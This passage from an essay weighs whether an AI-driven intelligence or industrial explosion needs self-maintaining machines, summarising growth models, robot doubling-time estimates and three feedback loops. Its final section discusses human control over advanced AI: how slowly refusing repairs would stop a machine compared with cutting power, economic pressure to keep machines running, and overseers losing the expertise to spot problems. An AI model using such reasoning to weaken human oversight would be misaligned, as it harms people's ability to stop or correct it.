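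The human share of AI research may shrink too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research in which people always keep some tasks, but fewer as AI improves. The model produces an explosion if the human share shrinks fast enough and AI becomes efficient enough for a fixed stock of chips to do all the extra work. The first condition looks likely to hold on recent trends, but the second is borderline. Both held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations.

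So an explosion does not require full automation, at least in this model. But the model assumes that the human share keeps shrinking at a steady rate relative to progress. If a few tasks turned out to be impossible to automate, the limit would stop rising. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, which might run short first.

A slow human step rules out the infinite kind of singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero. Yudkowsky's series of ever-shorter doublings ends after four years. If each doubling also needed a week of human work, the series would never end. But the first 20 doublings, which multiply speed by about a million, would take only four years and 20 weeks.

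### Three feedback loops

Whether people can keep up with the repairs depends on what is growing. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms that run on existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI also designs better chips. In the full-stack loop, AI and robots also build more chips, along with the factories and power stations needed to make and power them.

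The software loop does not need machines to do physical maintenance, because the amount of hardware can stay the same. It is also the fastest loop. Chan and colleagues note that a company can deploy improved software almost immediately, while new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They cite estimates suggesting that, once AI research is fully automated, its pace could rise tenfold within about eighteen months if no other bottleneck appeared. They list four things that might slow it down, none of which is a shortage of repair technicians: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs of three months or more.

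The chip-technology loop can also use human maintenance. People could run the factories that make the new chips and replace the old chips with them. This would slow the loop, but the number of machines to maintain would not have to rise.

In the full-stack loop, the amount of maintenance labour needed does rise. Suppose a million people maintain the machinery at the start, the machinery doubles every year, and each person can look after a fixed amount. Maintenance would require about a billion people after ten years and about eight billion, roughly everyone alive, after thirteen. Better tools would delay the shortage, but this growth cannot continue for long unless machines take over the maintenance.

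The loops can also combine before that happens. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Humans still do most of the other work, presumably including most repairs, when growth takes off. The result depends on how strongly progress in one sector helps the others, and a simple simulation is weak evidence for a date. But it clearly shows that, in theory, a singularity does not require self-maintaining machines first.

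### The industrial explosion

Forethought's researchers call very rapid growth of the physical economy an *industrial explosion*. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human help, and finally machines build things atom by atom. People could repair the machines in the first phase but, by definition, not in the second.

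Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would greatly raise economic growth under a wide range of assumptions, whereas automating research alone might not. Self-reproduction is therefore the ability in the HAL example that comes closest to being sufficient for a singularity, in the sense of very fast change. Self-repair alone would not increase the number of robots.

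Binder uses official tables of what each American industry buys from the others to estimate how fast such an economy could grow. As an example with made-up figures, suppose a single industry spends 50 cents of each dollar of output on materials and energy and 10 cents on replacing worn-out equipment. That leaves 40 cents for new equipment. If each dollar of yearly output requires 50 cents' worth of equipment, the industry can grow at a rate of 0.40/0.50, or 0.8 a year, and double in about ten months. If equipment wore out twice as fast, the rate would fall to 0.6 and doubling would take fourteen months.

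Binder's longer analysis, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, does this for nearly 400 industries, assuming today's technology and no human workers. The table shows the results for factories that run around the clock. Each row adds to the one above.

| What the estimate includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months |
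| Delays in delivery and construction | 14 months |
| Some output for people to consume | 26 months |

These figures already include ordinary wear. The analysis assumes that equipment ages at the same rate regardless of use. If wear rose with use, the growth rate in the first row would drop only from 0.85 a year to about 0.825.

The robots' lifespan could matter much more. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working day and night would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. If it wore out every week, as in Lee's example of the failing elbow, and nobody could repair it, replacements would cost about $1.6 million a year, six times the value of the work. An industrial explosion therefore needs robots that last, or that other robots can repair cheaply.

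Other estimates are in a similar range. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from a $100,000 robot that pays for itself in under six months, and concludes that the robot population might double in a matter of months. Denain and Rivière looked at how much past wars sped up production, and found that a similar surge would double the output of established kinds of robot every 10 to 16 months. But this doubling applies only to robots, and people would still run the rest of the economy.

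Binder does not expect yearly doubling to start at once, because today's economy has too few machine tools and robots, and electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling advanced chip production every year could also be tricky, depending on whether much higher spending could make up for the industry's complexity and long lead times. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, and that it could build extra capacity in advance. This addresses the cost better than it addresses whether such a complicated industry can expand that quickly. Another reader asked who would buy all the output. Somebody has to want the factories for growth to happen, but the demand does not strictly have to come from consumers, since a government in an arms race might want factories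 for their own sake.

The most basic objection is that the calculation starts with full automation. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the calculation. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This seems fair, because Binder assumes robots that can do all the maintenance, an ability Lee thinks may be fifty years away.

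Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect the approach to full automation to be slow. In their model every task is a "weak link", so output depends heavily on the tasks that people still do. If automation continues at its historical pace, American growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

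Their result and the six-year simulation differ mostly in how quickly the human share shrinks. In both, making machines faster at the tasks they already do is not enough. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023.

### Control and pay

One could reply that a machine that depends on technicians stays under human control. By Vinge's definition, that control would not rule out a singularity, because a superhuman machine that people could switch off would still be superhuman. Human control does matter if a singularity has to involve losing it, as the analyst Brian Jackson proposed.

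Refusing to repair a machine would stop it only slowly. At the failure rate in Meta's cluster, a cluster without replacements would lose only about 9 per cent of its processors over the eighteen months in which research might become ten times faster. Cutting off the electricity would stop the machine at once, so whatever control people have over it comes more from running its power supply than from repairing it.

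They would also have to want to use it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) describes an example economy in which physical work needs ten million times as much computing power to automate as mental work. Machines take over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. For the eighty years in between, people earn about half of all income by doing physical jobs. These dates assume that computing power grows by 22 per cent a year. If it doubled every year, machines would take over the physical work in less than 27 years. Either way, technicians would have a strong reason to keep the machines running.

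A few workers might refuse, but an employer could hire others, and a country that shut down its machines might fall behind one that didn't. Binder makes this argument about bans on automation, and thinks that with so much money at stake, "Someone would say yes." Companies and governments do sometimes agree to hold back, so this outcome is not inevitable, but they would have to agree while the machines were still making them richer.

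They would also need to know when to stop. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise to notice that something has gone wrong. A technician could replace a power supply and check every voltage without learning what the computer was doing.
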